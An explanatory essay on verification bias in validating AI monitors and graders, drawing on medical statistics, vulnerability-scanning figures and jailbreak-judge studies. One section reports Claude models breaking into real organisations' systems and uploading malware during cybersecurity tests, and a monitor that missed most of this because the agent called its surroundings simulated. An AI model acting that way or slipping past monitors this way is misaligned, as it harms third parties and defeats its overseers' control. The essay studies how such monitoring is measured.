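# Validating AI judgments when the confirming evidence is shaped by the AI itself

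## How an AI's flag can produce its own confirmation

AI systems now read material that people have no time to read, such as computer code, medical notes and the records of other AI systems' work, and flag items that appear to contain a problem. People then review some of the flagged items, and the share they accept serves as a measure of the system's accuracy. If reviewers accept nine in ten, the system seems to be right nine times in ten.

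Reviewers' verdicts are sound evidence of an AI system's accuracy only when they don't depend on the system's own judgment, and often they do. That judgment may determine which cases people open, how long they spend on them, what they expect to find, and what happens to the case afterwards. The system has then produced part of the evidence that confirms it, and its measured accuracy is usually too high, sometimes by a lot.

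A clear example is how large AI companies monitor their internal AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files. The agents' work includes safety research and training new models, and the companies worry that a misaligned agent might sabotage it. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the system they have built. A separate AI model, the monitor, reads the transcript of each agent's actions afterwards and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then read what it flagged, judge whether it is concerning, and decide what to do.

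A grader is similar to a monitor. It is an AI system that scores or labels the outputs of other systems. (Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word more broadly, to include scoring by ordinary code and by people.) AI companies rely on monitors because people cannot check AI output fast enough, and medicine has begun to rely on graders for the same reason. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that one vendor's software drafts the notes for more than a million patient encounters a week.

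A flag here means the AI's positive judgment on a case, together with any explanation it attaches. The explanation matters because a reviewer who reads it sees the argument for one side before opening the file.

An evaluator scores a monitor or a grader by comparing its flags with reference verdicts, the judgments that the evaluator treats as the truth. Medicine calls such a verdict the reference standard, and psychology calls it the criterion. Reference verdicts vary in quality. Abou Mrad and colleagues contrast a surgical risk calculator, whose builders could look up whether each of 1.4 million patients had died or suffered a complication, with a model for reading retinal photographs, whose builders had to use the majority view of at least seven ophthalmologists. They also describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists, given the same guidelines and transcripts,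 reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist supplied the verdicts.

### A running example

Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts, 1,000 of which contain a real violation of the company's rules. The monitor flags 600 of those 1,000, along with 990 clean transcripts. These numbers are invented to show how large the distortions can get.

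| | Violation | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 990 | 1,590 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 98,010 | 98,410 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Three fractions from this table do most of the work in any discussion of accuracy.

- Precision is the share of flagged cases that truly contain the problem: 600 of 1,590, or 37.7%. Doctors call it positive predictive value.
- Recall is the share of all true problems that the AI flags: 600 of 1,000, or 60%. Doctors call it sensitivity.
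- Specificity is the share of clean cases that the AI correctly leaves alone: 98,010 of 99,000, or 99%.

The monitor is right about 99% of clean transcripts but wrong about most of its flags, because clean transcripts outnumber violations by 99 to 1. It wrongly flags 1% of the 99,000 clean transcripts, or 990, which is more than the 600 violations it caught.

The same imbalance makes accuracy, the share of all cases judged correctly, close to useless. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, decline to use it and note that for a disease with a prevalence of one in a thousand, a test that always comes back negative is 99.9% accurate. In the running example, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, while the actual monitor, which catches 600 violations, is 98.6% accurate.

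The company doesn't see this table, so it has to infer the fractions above from the 1,590 flags and whatever verdicts its staff reach.

### Four routes from the flag to the evidence

A flag can determine which cases anyone checks. In the 1980s, as Kohn and colleagues recount, doctors did not routinely order a brain scan for every patient with a sudden neurological deficit. A headache often prompted them to order one, because they believed headache was a sign of bleeding in the brain. A study confined to scanned patients would therefore include few who had bleeding without a headache, and headache would look like a better detector of bleeding than it was. This is called partial verification. Only some cases get a reference verdict, and the test result influences which ones do.

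The effect can be large. *Verification bias* (O'Sullivan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) cites a meta-analysis of a stool blood test for bowel cancer, in which investigators often sent only the patients with positive results for a colonoscopy. The test's estimated sensitivity was 0.70 in studies with that flaw and 0.36 in studies without it.

Sometimes it is barely possible to check the negatives. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) describes this problem with PET scans for cancer that has spread. Surgeons can biopsy only the hotspots, because where the scan shows nothing, they have no site to sample. A reviewer with a long unflagged transcript is in a similar position, since nothing marks which step to recheck.

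Even if people check both groups, the flag can determine how hard they look. Kohn and colleagues give the example of a child with mild appendicitis that would clear up without treatment. If the child has pain in the lower right abdomen, surgeons operate, find an inflamed appendix, and count the pain as a correct positive sign. If the child has no such pain, doctors wait, the inflammation subsides, and they count the absence of pain as a correct negative. So the test appears correct whatever its result. This is differential verification, in which flagged and unflagged cases are both checked but the checks differ in strength. A company does the same if its investigators spend an afternoon reading the server logs for each flagged transcript and skim the others. It then records a subtle violation only if the monitor flagged it.

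The flag can also sway the person who gives the verdict. *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching text from SIOP, the professional society of industrial and organisational psychologists, describes a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates the employee's decision-making. The rating may reflect the score as much as the decisions. If anyone later uses such ratings to show that the test predicts performance, they are relying on evidence that the test itself may have influenced, a problem called contamination.

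Contamination also occurs in serious research. Kohn and colleagues describe a study in which two cardiologists decided which breathless patients had heart failure. The investigators carefully hid the result of the blood test under study from the cardiologists, who still saw the chest X-rays. The study then reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. This finding established only that the cardiologists had given heart size a lot of weight.

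Finally, people act on flags, and their actions can change the outcomes used to check them. Suppose a bank's model marks a customer as likely to default. If the bank cuts the customer's credit, the cut can leave the customer short of cash and lead to a missed payment, which helps make the prediction come true. Action can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm, as when the bank offers an easier repayment plan and that prevents the default.

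Acting on an AI's flag may also feed back into the AI. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied a commercial crime-prediction algorithm to police records of drug offences in Oakland, California. They then simulated what would happen if police recorded 20% more crime in the predicted hotspots they were sent to and the algorithm learned from the new records. The algorithm predicted with steadily greater confidence that crime would occur where it had already sent police. Ensign and Friedler (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, later used a mathematical model to prove why such a loop can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Graders are open to the same problem, because a grader becomes "part of the intervention it was built to measure", in the words of Abou Mrad and colleagues, once a team uses its scores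 to choose prompts or train a model.

The policing case also shows that the routes occur together in practice. Patrols go where crime is predicted, which is selective checking. They may look harder once there, and what they find changes the next prediction. Distinguishing the routes is still useful when validating a system, because they distort different figures and need different corrections.

Medical researchers worked on these problems long before AI monitors existed. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein asked why so many tests had looked promising at first but proved worthless. They partly blamed studies that failed to establish the true diagnosis independently of the test. In 1983, Begg and Greenes gave the problem of selective checking its usual name, verification bias, and developed a correction that statisticians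 still use.

Psychologists validate a hiring test against a criterion such as later job performance. They call it criterion contamination when something extraneous, such as a rater's knowledge of the test score, affects the criterion. Brogden and Taylor (1950) complained in *The theory and classification of criterion bias* that their colleagues insisted on validation but put little effort into working out how to construct the criterion. SIOP still teaches a list of biases adapted from theirs.

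### The example as the company sees it

Reviewers read all 1,590 flagged transcripts, and they see the flag and the monitor's explanation before reading each one. If they confirm 97% of the true flags and 40% of the false ones, they make 582 correct confirmations and 396 mistaken ones, 978 in all. The confirmation rate, the share of reviewed flags that reviewers accept as correct, is then 978 of 1,590, or 61.5%.

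If the company reports this as precision, it will believe its monitor is right about three times in five, when the true figure is closer to three in eight. Two in five of the 978 violations it has recorded never took place.

The company's own records would show little of this. Its reviewers rejected 612 flags, well over a third of the total, which looks like healthy scepticism. Their decisions do add information, since they accept true flags far more often than false ones. The problem is that they still accept 40% of false flags, a rate usually written *f*. There are so many false flags that each ten-point increase in *f* adds 99 mistaken confirmations and raises the confirmation rate by about six points. Whether 40% is realistic depends on how reviewers behave, but a high figure is plausible. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved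 the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

The recall figure is off by more, and for a different reason. The monitor missed 400 violations. No one reads unflagged transcripts, so the company finds these only by accident, when an employee stumbles on one or something breaks. If it finds 20, it counts 978 violations caught and 20 missed, and calculates a recall of 98% when the true figure is 60%.

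Nearly all of the error in that 98% comes from the 380 violations that nobody found, rather than from swayed reviewers. Even if reviewers had judged every flag correctly, the company would have counted 600 violations caught and 20 missed, for a recall of 96.8%.

By contrast, selective checking can leave precision unchanged. In *Verification Bias*, Alonzo (2014) works through a hypothetical study of 1,000 people, 100 of them ill, with a test whose true sensitivity is 80% and true specificity 90%. The investigators verify everyone who tests positive but only a tenth of those who test negative. If they analyse only the verified patients, sensitivity appears to be 98% and specificity 47%. Precision is 47% with or without the missing verdicts, because it concerns only people who tested positive, and the investigators verified all of them.

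*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulations of algorithms that search electronic health records. Across 162 scenarios, ignoring the unequal checking overstated sensitivity by 0.129 on average and understated specificity by 0.381, but did not affect precision.

De Groot and colleagues note that precision stays unbiased only if the decision to check a case depends on the test result and nothing else. A company loses this protection if its reviewers get through only some of the flags and start with the most alarming.

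The error in specificity differs between monitoring and these medical studies because they treat unchecked cases differently. The medical analyses drop them, which removes mostly healthy people with correct negative results and lowers specificity. A company is more likely to assume that a transcript nobody complained about is clean, which gives the monitor a measured specificity of 99.4%, against a true 99%. The error is small only because violations are so rare that a few hundred of them make little difference among 99,000 clean transcripts.

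The company's precision and recall figures are both too high, for different reasons. Checking a random sample of unflagged transcripts would correct most of the error in recall, and hiding the flags from reviewers would reduce the error in precision. Neither change would have much effect on the other figure.

OpenAI reports a figure comparable to the 98%. Its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, a recall of 100% against the cases people noticed. GovAI objects that this reveals little if employees catch only the obvious cases. The same objection applies to the 20 accidental discoveries in the example, since a violation subtle enough to get past the monitor may well get past a colleague too.

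## Working out what a reported confirmation rate counts

Unlike the company in the running example, someone who reads the same 61.5% figure in an announcement does not know how it was produced. They need to find out before they can learn much from it, and the answers to five questions provide most of that information.

- Who chose the cases? If reviewers read every flag, or a random sample, the rate describes all the flags. If someone picked the most serious or most convincing ones, it describes only those.
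- What did the reviewer see? The AI's explanation has less room to sway a reviewer who must also run a test.
- What does silence count as? People ignore many flags. An evaluator can treat an ignored flag as correct, treat it as wrong or leave it out, and the choice can move the rate by tens of points.
- Who was free to disagree? A reviewer needs the knowledge and standing to reject a flag, and ideally gains nothing either way.
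- What happened to the unflagged cases? If nobody looked at them, the figure can't tell anyone about recall.

The largest public set of figures to try these on comes from Anthropic (2026), which uses its Claude models, including Claude Mythos Preview, to look for security vulnerabilities in open-source software and posts the results on a dashboard. The dashboard showed these totals on 2 November 2026.

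| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports went through the firms, so the reports are not a subset of the 6,009 confirmed findings, even though the order of the rows may suggest it. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and it warns that these may contain false positives. This means 63% of the reported findings were sent without a firm's verdict. Readers of Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* could easily assume otherwise, because under that policy reports generally reflect findings that a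 human researcher has confirmed.

### Who chose the cases

Anthropic prioritizes critical- and high-severity findings. Until a firm has looked at a finding, its only severity rating is Claude's. Claude's judgment therefore helps determine which of its findings people check.

In figures from May 2026, most of the candidates that had been reviewed were ones the model itself had rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an early update on the programme, reports that Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidates and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202, or 28%. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* puts the total reviewed by outside firms at 1,900, so about 150 of the other 16,817 candidates had been reviewed, or less than 1%.

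In the same article, Echo, a software supply chain company, warns that the 1,900 were probably not a random sample, so their 90.8% confirmation rate may describe mainly the best candidates.

The warning is fair, although sorting by severity may not have raised the rate. Subtracting one set of May figures from the other suggests that about 139 of the 148 lower-rated findings, or 94%, held up too. This estimate is rough because Anthropic assessed a few of the 1,752 findings itself. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it picked those 148, or which of the high-rated findings went first. If the firms tended to receive findings with a clean, repeatable crash, the rate would be too high for the remaining findings, whatever their severity.

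The confirmation rate can depend heavily on which cases are reviewed. Suppose the company's reviewers in the running example have time for only 400 of the 1,590 flags. They choose the ones the monitor rates as most alarming, and 280 of these are real violations. If they confirm 97% of true flags and 40% of false ones, as before, they accept 272 true flags and 48 false ones, or 320 in all. The confirmation rate rises from 61.5% to 80%, while the monitor's precision over all its flags is still 37.7%.

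On the November dashboard, 31,590 candidates have no verdict from any firm. Precision across all candidates would be 15.8% if all of these were wrong, 57% if half were right, and 99% if all were right. Neither extreme is likely, but the 94.2% confirmation rate among reviewed candidates can't narrow the range unless there is some reason to think they resemble the unreviewed ones.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), which defines the terms, counts every distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" as a candidate before any triage, so a low confirmation rate across all candidates would not be a bad result. But anyone planning how many people are needed to work through the remaining 31,590 candidates needs that rate and doesn't have it.

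In May, Anthropic applied the confirmation rate from 1,752 reviewed findings to all 6,202. Reviewers had confirmed 62.4% of the 1,752 as truly high or critical, so the company projected nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. It was right to include only findings that Claude had rated the same way. But the projection assumes that the 4,450 unreviewed findings are as likely to be truly high or critical as those reviewed first. Reviewing a random sample of a few hundred unreviewed findings would have tested that assumption.

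### What the reviewers saw and what they counted as true

This is not blind review, because the firms know that Claude considers every case they receive a vulnerability. But they have to reproduce each issue, and Anthropic deserves credit for requiring it, because a reviewer who has made the program misbehave has proof that doesn't depend on Claude's argument. The firms also rejected 367 findings. The 94.2% confirmation rate is decent evidence on whether Claude imagined bugs in the cases reviewed.

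The firms test whether a bug is real, so the rate doesn't measure how much the bugs matter. It counts as true both bugs that somebody had already reported and "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to address, perhaps because an attacker can't normally reach the code or because the project doesn't undertake to resist that kind of attack. Anthropic explains that it relies on the firms for this count and learns whether a maintainer plans to fix a bug only after the maintainer has assessed the report. It adds that the firms may have misclassified some findings, and advises treating the rate as only one proxy for impact.

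The confirmation rate in the May update varies widely depending on what counts as confirmed. Claude had rated all 1,752 findings high or critical. Reviewers accepted 90.6% as valid, but only 62.4% as high or critical. The first figure is enough for someone who takes a flag to mean "there is a bug here", but a security team that drops other work for every high-severity alert needs the second.

The November dashboard's figures on severity seem more favorable. Its table compares Claude's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings, and the two match exactly in 88% of cases. Of the 1,430 findings that Claude rated high or critical, the firms put 1,373 (96%) in the same range.

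Claude may have improved between the 62.4% figure in May and the 96% figure in November, but the two figures also cover different cases. The May figure includes everything that reviewers assessed in that range, including false positives. The November table covers only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which lists those it has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic prioritizes reporting serious ones. A finding that Claude rated critical but a firm downgraded to low is therefore less likely to be on the ledger. This selection probably explains some of the agreement.

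The headline rate has risen too, from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck asks how the rate accounts for the roughly 1,654 findings now marked as duplicates and 419 withdrawn. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has been a persistent critic, but the question is a good one. Anthropic explains that it stopped counting duplicates of its own findings, and some withdrawn ones, in three totals: all reports to maintainers, direct reports, and acknowledgements. That list does not include the numbers reviewed and confirmed. If one bug appears several times among the 6,376, each copy may count as a separate success. The 3.4-point rise could reflect a better model, an easier mix of cases or bookkeeping, and the published totals don't separate these causes.

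### Who was free to disagree

Maintainers can reject a finding without worrying about the client, and they know things about their software that aren't evident from the code. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Temporal Server that Claude rated critical. The maintainers rated it low, at 2.3 out of 10, because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. In another program, MinIO, Claude rated a flaw critical, an outside firm rated it high, and the maintainers rated it medium.

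The pattern extends beyond two cases. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, while maintainers put 51.3% there. This isn't a random sample either, since it includes only findings that a maintainer chose to rate, but the gap is much larger than the one between Claude and the firms. Anthropic attributes the gap to project-specific rules that maintainers apply and Claude can't see, and its policy is generally to defer to the maintainers.

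The best-documented disagreement comes from curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, describes a report he received in May 2026 of a Mythos scan that listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". The curl security team spent some hours on them and found one low-severity vulnerability, one ordinary bug, and three false positives, which described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions.

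"Confirmed" here meant that the AI had checked its own work. According to the report's note on method, the model had re-inspected the source code to verify every candidate before recording it. No person outside the scan had agreed with any of the findings until the curl team read the list.

Garrity cites this result when questioning Anthropic's true positive rate. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the scan did not go through the dashboard's triage. Someone with access to the model ran it and sent the report directly to Stenberg, so no security firm could remove the false positives first. One success in five is also very little data, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 72%. Finally, curl is one of the most heavily audited programs, so real vulnerabilities are rare there, which lowers precision as rare violations did in the running example.

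A second curl result is more informative. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that in November 2026, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had signed up for sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers went through all of them.

| Curl's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11.1% |
| Just a bug | 36 | 80.0% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 6.7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2.2% |

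The completely wrong one had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

The scanner was right about five of the 45 vulnerabilities it claimed, or 11%. But 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, so a rule like the dashboard's, which counts any real bug, including "won't fix" findings, would give a figure close to 91%, not far from 94.2%. A firm can accurately report a high confirmation rate for the same kind of output that a maintainer has good reason to find exasperating. Stenberg concludes that the reports are of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

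Maintainers are not neutral judges either, because accepting a vulnerability means publishing an advisory and preparing a fix. curl had also recently decided to raise its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities, so some of the 36 might have passed a year earlier. Stenberg mentions this change. A reader who didn't know about it and compared the 11% with older curl figures would blame the scanner for the whole drop.

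### What silence counts as

On the dashboard, "acknowledged by maintainer" means only that the maintainer has responded to the report, so by that definition a reply rejecting the finding would count. The 3,635 acknowledgements, 71% of reports, therefore measure how often maintainers respond, not how often they agree.

Patches are better evidence, and Anthropic calls them a more reliable proxy than its true positive rate, though a slow one. The 629 patches amount to 12% of reports, but that figure does not estimate precision. An unpatched finding may be wrong, trivial or still awaiting a fix, and several maintainers have told Anthropic that they are short of capacity. A patch also does not show that the flaw was a vulnerability. Curl, for example, has been fixing the bugs from its November list that it declined to call vulnerabilities.

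Pending cases can obscure a rate in the same way. On 9 November, while curl's maintainers were still working through their 45 reports, VulnCheck counted 19 of the 34 then public as rejected, or 56%. By 18 November, when Stenberg wrote, the maintainers had decided that 40 of the 45 were not vulnerabilities, or 89%. Counting every report not yet rejected on 9 November as accepted would have greatly overstated the confirmation rate.

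Missing responses matter most when people aren't required to respond. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced a tool that reads proposed code changes and comments on possible bugs. The company had been using it on nearly all of its own changes. As evidence that its engineers largely agreed with the tool, it reported that they had marked less than 1% of findings incorrect.

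The meaning of that figure depends on whether engineers must judge every finding. If they must, fewer than one in a hundred marked wrong is an excellent result. If they can skip findings they don't believe, most wrong findings may never be marked, because marking takes a moment's effort and does little for an engineer who has a change to ship.

To illustrate the range, suppose the company in the running example sends its 1,590 flags to the staff responsible for each agent, with a button for reporting a mistake. The staff act on 300 flags, press the button for 15, and ignore the other 1,275.

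| How the company treats the 1,275 ignored flags | Calculation | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|
| As correct | 1,575 of 1,590 | 99.1% |
| Left out | 300 of 315 | 95.2% |
| As wrong | 300 of 1,590 | 18.9% |

The company could truthfully announce that staff had marked less than 1% of flags incorrect, but none of the three calculations is close to the true precision of 37.7%.

Anthropic does not say in the announcement how it counts findings that engineers ignored, or what share of findings received any mark. It also does not define the "acceptance rate" shown on the customer dashboard. Engineers may have left many findings unmarked. The tool averages 7.5 findings on changes of more than 1,000 lines, and Anthropic justifies it partly by saying that developers are stretched thin and skim much of what they review. They may well skim the tool's comments too.

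Either an excellent reviewer or a mediocre one could produce the "less than 1%" figure. Publishing how many findings engineers fixed, rejected and left alone would make it much easier to tell which kind the tool is. The figure's ambiguity doesn't suggest that the tool is poor. Its agents try to verify each bug before reporting it, and the announcement describes a one-line change that would have broken a service's authentication, which the engineer said they would not have caught alone.

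### What happened to the unflagged cases

Neither a confirmation rate nor an empty list of flags measures what the AI missed. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) recounts how Stenberg posted in August 2026 that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system, which produced 29 reports within a day and eventually led to six published vulnerabilities. AISLE sells a competing product, but the episode still shows that two capable scanners can both find nothing while vulnerabilities remain.

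A search for incidents at Anthropic raises the same issue on a much larger scale. In July 2026 the company reviewed records of cybersecurity tests in which Claude had to break into a practice target. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left some test environments connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have got online found three incidents of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The two organisations the company had managed to reach had not noticed anything, so waiting for complaints would not have worked.

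The initial review missed a fourth incident, from January. In its fuller report that September, Anthropic explained that it had relied on an AI agent's search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator, and a scan of that set revealed the incident. Reading the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have helped, because the transcript wasn't among them. That figure had looked like a complete count of the relevant cases, but it included only those the search had found.

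Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that remained. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the four incidents again was a useful check, because missing one would have told the company that something was wrong with the scan. But it is weak evidence about recall, partly because there were only four. A scan that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen.

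That calculation is also generous, because it treats the known incidents as a random sample of all incidents. The known incidents all came from tests built by one outside partner and involved the same sort of exercise. Anthropic knew about them because earlier scans had detected them, and it knew what they looked like when it designed the new scan. If an incident left no web address or public IP address in its transcript, the filter would have removed that transcript, along with some 472 million others, and Claude would never have read it.

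Claude might also misread what it did receive. The report describes a test of a different Claude-based monitor on the most serious incident, in which a model uploaded malicious software to a public code registry. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept reasoning that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. The monitor would have caught another incident, but probably only because the model in that case had noticed the harm and described it. An AI reader may therefore do best on incidents where the model describes the harm, and a scan that relies on such a reader could find every known case again while missing those where the model doesn't.

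Anthropic does not claim a recall figure for the scan, and its finding of no other serious cases is useful given the size of the search. To estimate how many serious cases remain, someone would have to use other methods to examine a random sample of the transcripts that the filter or Claude passed over.

### What each figure supports

In the table, "precision overall" means precision across everything the AI flagged in that exercise, whether or not anyone reviewed it.

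| Reported figure | What it supports | Main reason it goes no further |
|---|---|---|
| Firms confirmed 94.2% of 6,376 reviewed candidates | Precision among reviewed flags, where any real bug counts | 31,590 candidates have no firm's verdict, and the reviewed ones were not a random sample |
| Reviewers confirmed 62.4% of 1,752 findings as high or critical (May) | Precision among reviewed flags, where severity must hold too | The other 4,450 high-rated findings may differ |
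| Maintainers acknowledged 3,635 of 5,087 reports | None | A reply is not agreement |
| Maintainers patched 629 of 5,087 reports | None | Unpatched findings may be wrong or merely waiting |
| Curl accepted 1 of 5 "confirmed" vulnerabilities | Precision overall, for that scan | Five findings in one unusually well-audited program |
| Curl accepted 5 of 45 as vulnerabilities, and 41 of 45 as real problems | Precision overall, for that scan, under either definition | One program, whose maintainers had just raised their bar |
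| Engineers marked under 1% of Code Review findings incorrect | None | Anthropic doesn't say how many findings engineers judged |
| Mythos and Codex Security reported nothing more in curl | None | Another tool then found six vulnerabilities |
| The 481-million-transcript scan re-found four of four known incidents | None; too few and too similar to estimate recall | Earlier searches had found all four, and nobody has reported sampling what the scan passed over |

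## Checking the cases the AI did not flag

Measuring recall requires people to read some of the cases the AI did not flag, and the company in the running example has read none of its 98,410 unflagged transcripts. Even after people read some, simply pooling the verdicts on flagged and unflagged cases gives the wrong estimate of recall.

### How selective checking distorts the figures

In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) start with an invented example in which doctors scan 500 patients for cancer. The doctors urge everyone with an abnormal scan to have a biopsy, and most do. A few patients with normal scans have one anyway.

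| | Biopsy found cancer | Biopsy found none | No biopsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Normal scan | 5 | 35 | 360 | 400 |

An analyst who uses only the 115 biopsied patients will count 55 cancers, of which the scan caught 50, and report a recall of 91%. Among the 60 biopsied patients without cancer, 35 had a normal scan, which gives a specificity of 58%.

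Both figures are wrong because the analysis includes only patients who had a biopsy. Of the patients with abnormal scans, 75% had one, compared with 10% of the others. The analysis therefore includes most of the cancers the scan caught but few of those it missed, which makes recall too high. It also includes most of the false alarms but few of the correct all-clears, which makes specificity too low.

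Precision can still be estimated, as in Alonzo's example, because it is calculated only from patients with abnormal scans. A quarter of those patients did not have a biopsy, but if their reasons were unrelated to whether they had cancer, the three-quarters who did are representative of the whole group.

Evaluators can create the same distortion by reviewing equal numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, which is a popular design. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm that flags 100 patient records out of 1,100. Reviewers read 50 flagged records and find 49 real cases, then read 50 unflagged records and find 3. The raw recall is 49 of 52, or 94.2%. But the 50 flagged records stand for 100 and the 50 unflagged ones stand for 1,000, so the 49 real cases represent about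 98 and the 3 misses about 60. The corrected recall is 62.0%, and the error grows as the condition gets rarer.

AI evaluations run into this as well. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built AI scanners that read transcripts of benchmark runs and look for faults in the benchmark. One scanner, running on GPT-5.4, looked for tasks that don't specify what form the answer should take, so that a correct answer may score as wrong. People reviewed 163 of its 895 transcripts and deliberately included a large share of the flagged ones. In the raw counts the scanner caught 14 of 20 violations, a recall of 70%. When Mohl and colleagues weighted each reviewed transcript by the number of transcripts it stood for, recall fell to 25% and specificity rose from 83% to 97%. Precision stayed at 37%. (The reviewers could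 see the scanner's output, so the weighted figures may still suffer from contamination.)

### High precision with almost no recall

Precision doesn't depend on unflagged cases, so a team can measure it perfectly and still know nothing about recall. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) demonstrates this for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an AI model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse. Researchers who invent or defend against jailbreaks usually have an AI judge decide which responses were harmful, and they report the share judged harmful as the attack's success rate.

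Gao tested four such judges on 596 responses. Three people had labelled every response, and their majority vote served as the reference verdict. No judge influenced which responses people checked, so partial verification cannot have affected the results. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Gao reports. About 270 of the 596 responses were harmful.

| Judge | Flagged | Truly harmful | Precision | Recall |
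|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 315 | 263 | 83.5% | 97.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 216 | 175 | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 47 | 94.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 16 | 88.9% | 5.9% |

The HarmBench classifier is a model trained for this one task. The other three are general language models given a short grading prompt. Their precision runs from 0.81 to 0.94 and their recall from 0.06 to 0.65.

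Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision in the table but missed 223 of the 270 harmful responses. A team that reviewed only the 50 responses it flagged would confirm 47 as harmful and conclude that the judge was excellent. The team would then report that attacks succeed 8% of the time, when people put the figure at 45%. Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision to remove false alarms. This helps with the HarmBench classifier, but for Qwen2.5-7B it would move the estimate slightly further from 45%, and Gao acknowledges that it does not correct for low recall.

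These were small open models, and Gao did not tune their prompts, so 6% and 17% can't be assumed to be typical of a current frontier model. But the confirmation rate on flagged cases would look just as good for a judge with 17% recall as for one with 97%.

### The correction, step by step

Labelling everything is rarely possible when there are 100,000 transcripts. The Begg and Greenes correction needs verdicts on only some cases from each group.

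Nobody can observe recall directly without knowing all the violations, but Bayes' theorem lets an evaluator rebuild it from quantities that are easier to get. The AI has judged every case, so the evaluator knows exactly how many it flagged (N₁) and how many it didn't (N₀). From the reviewed flags comes the share that are real violations (p₁), and from the reviewed unflagged cases the share that are violations the AI missed (p₀). Scaling each share up to the size of its group gives the estimates:

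- Violations caught: N₁ × p₁
- Violations missed: N₀ × p₀
- Recall: N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₀p₀)
- Specificity: N₀(1 − p₀) / (N₀(1 − p₀) + N₁(1 − p₁))

For the 500 scanned patients, this means the AI caught about 67 cancers (100 × 50/75) and missed 50 (400 × 5/40). Corrected recall is 67 of 117, or 57%, and corrected specificity is 91%. Before the correction, recall was 91% and specificity was 58%.

The method's one assumption is that, within each group, the cases people checked are as likely to be violations as the cases they didn't check. A random draw guarantees this, so the company should choose its unflagged transcripts at random. Such a sample is called an audit sample.

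Suppose the company draws 2,000 of its 98,410 unflagged transcripts at random and has people read them without knowing what the monitor decided. They find 8 violations, or 0.4%. At that rate, the monitor missed about 394 violations across all 98,410 transcripts, close to the true 400. If careful review has also established that 600 of the flags are right, estimated recall is 600 of 994, or about 60%.

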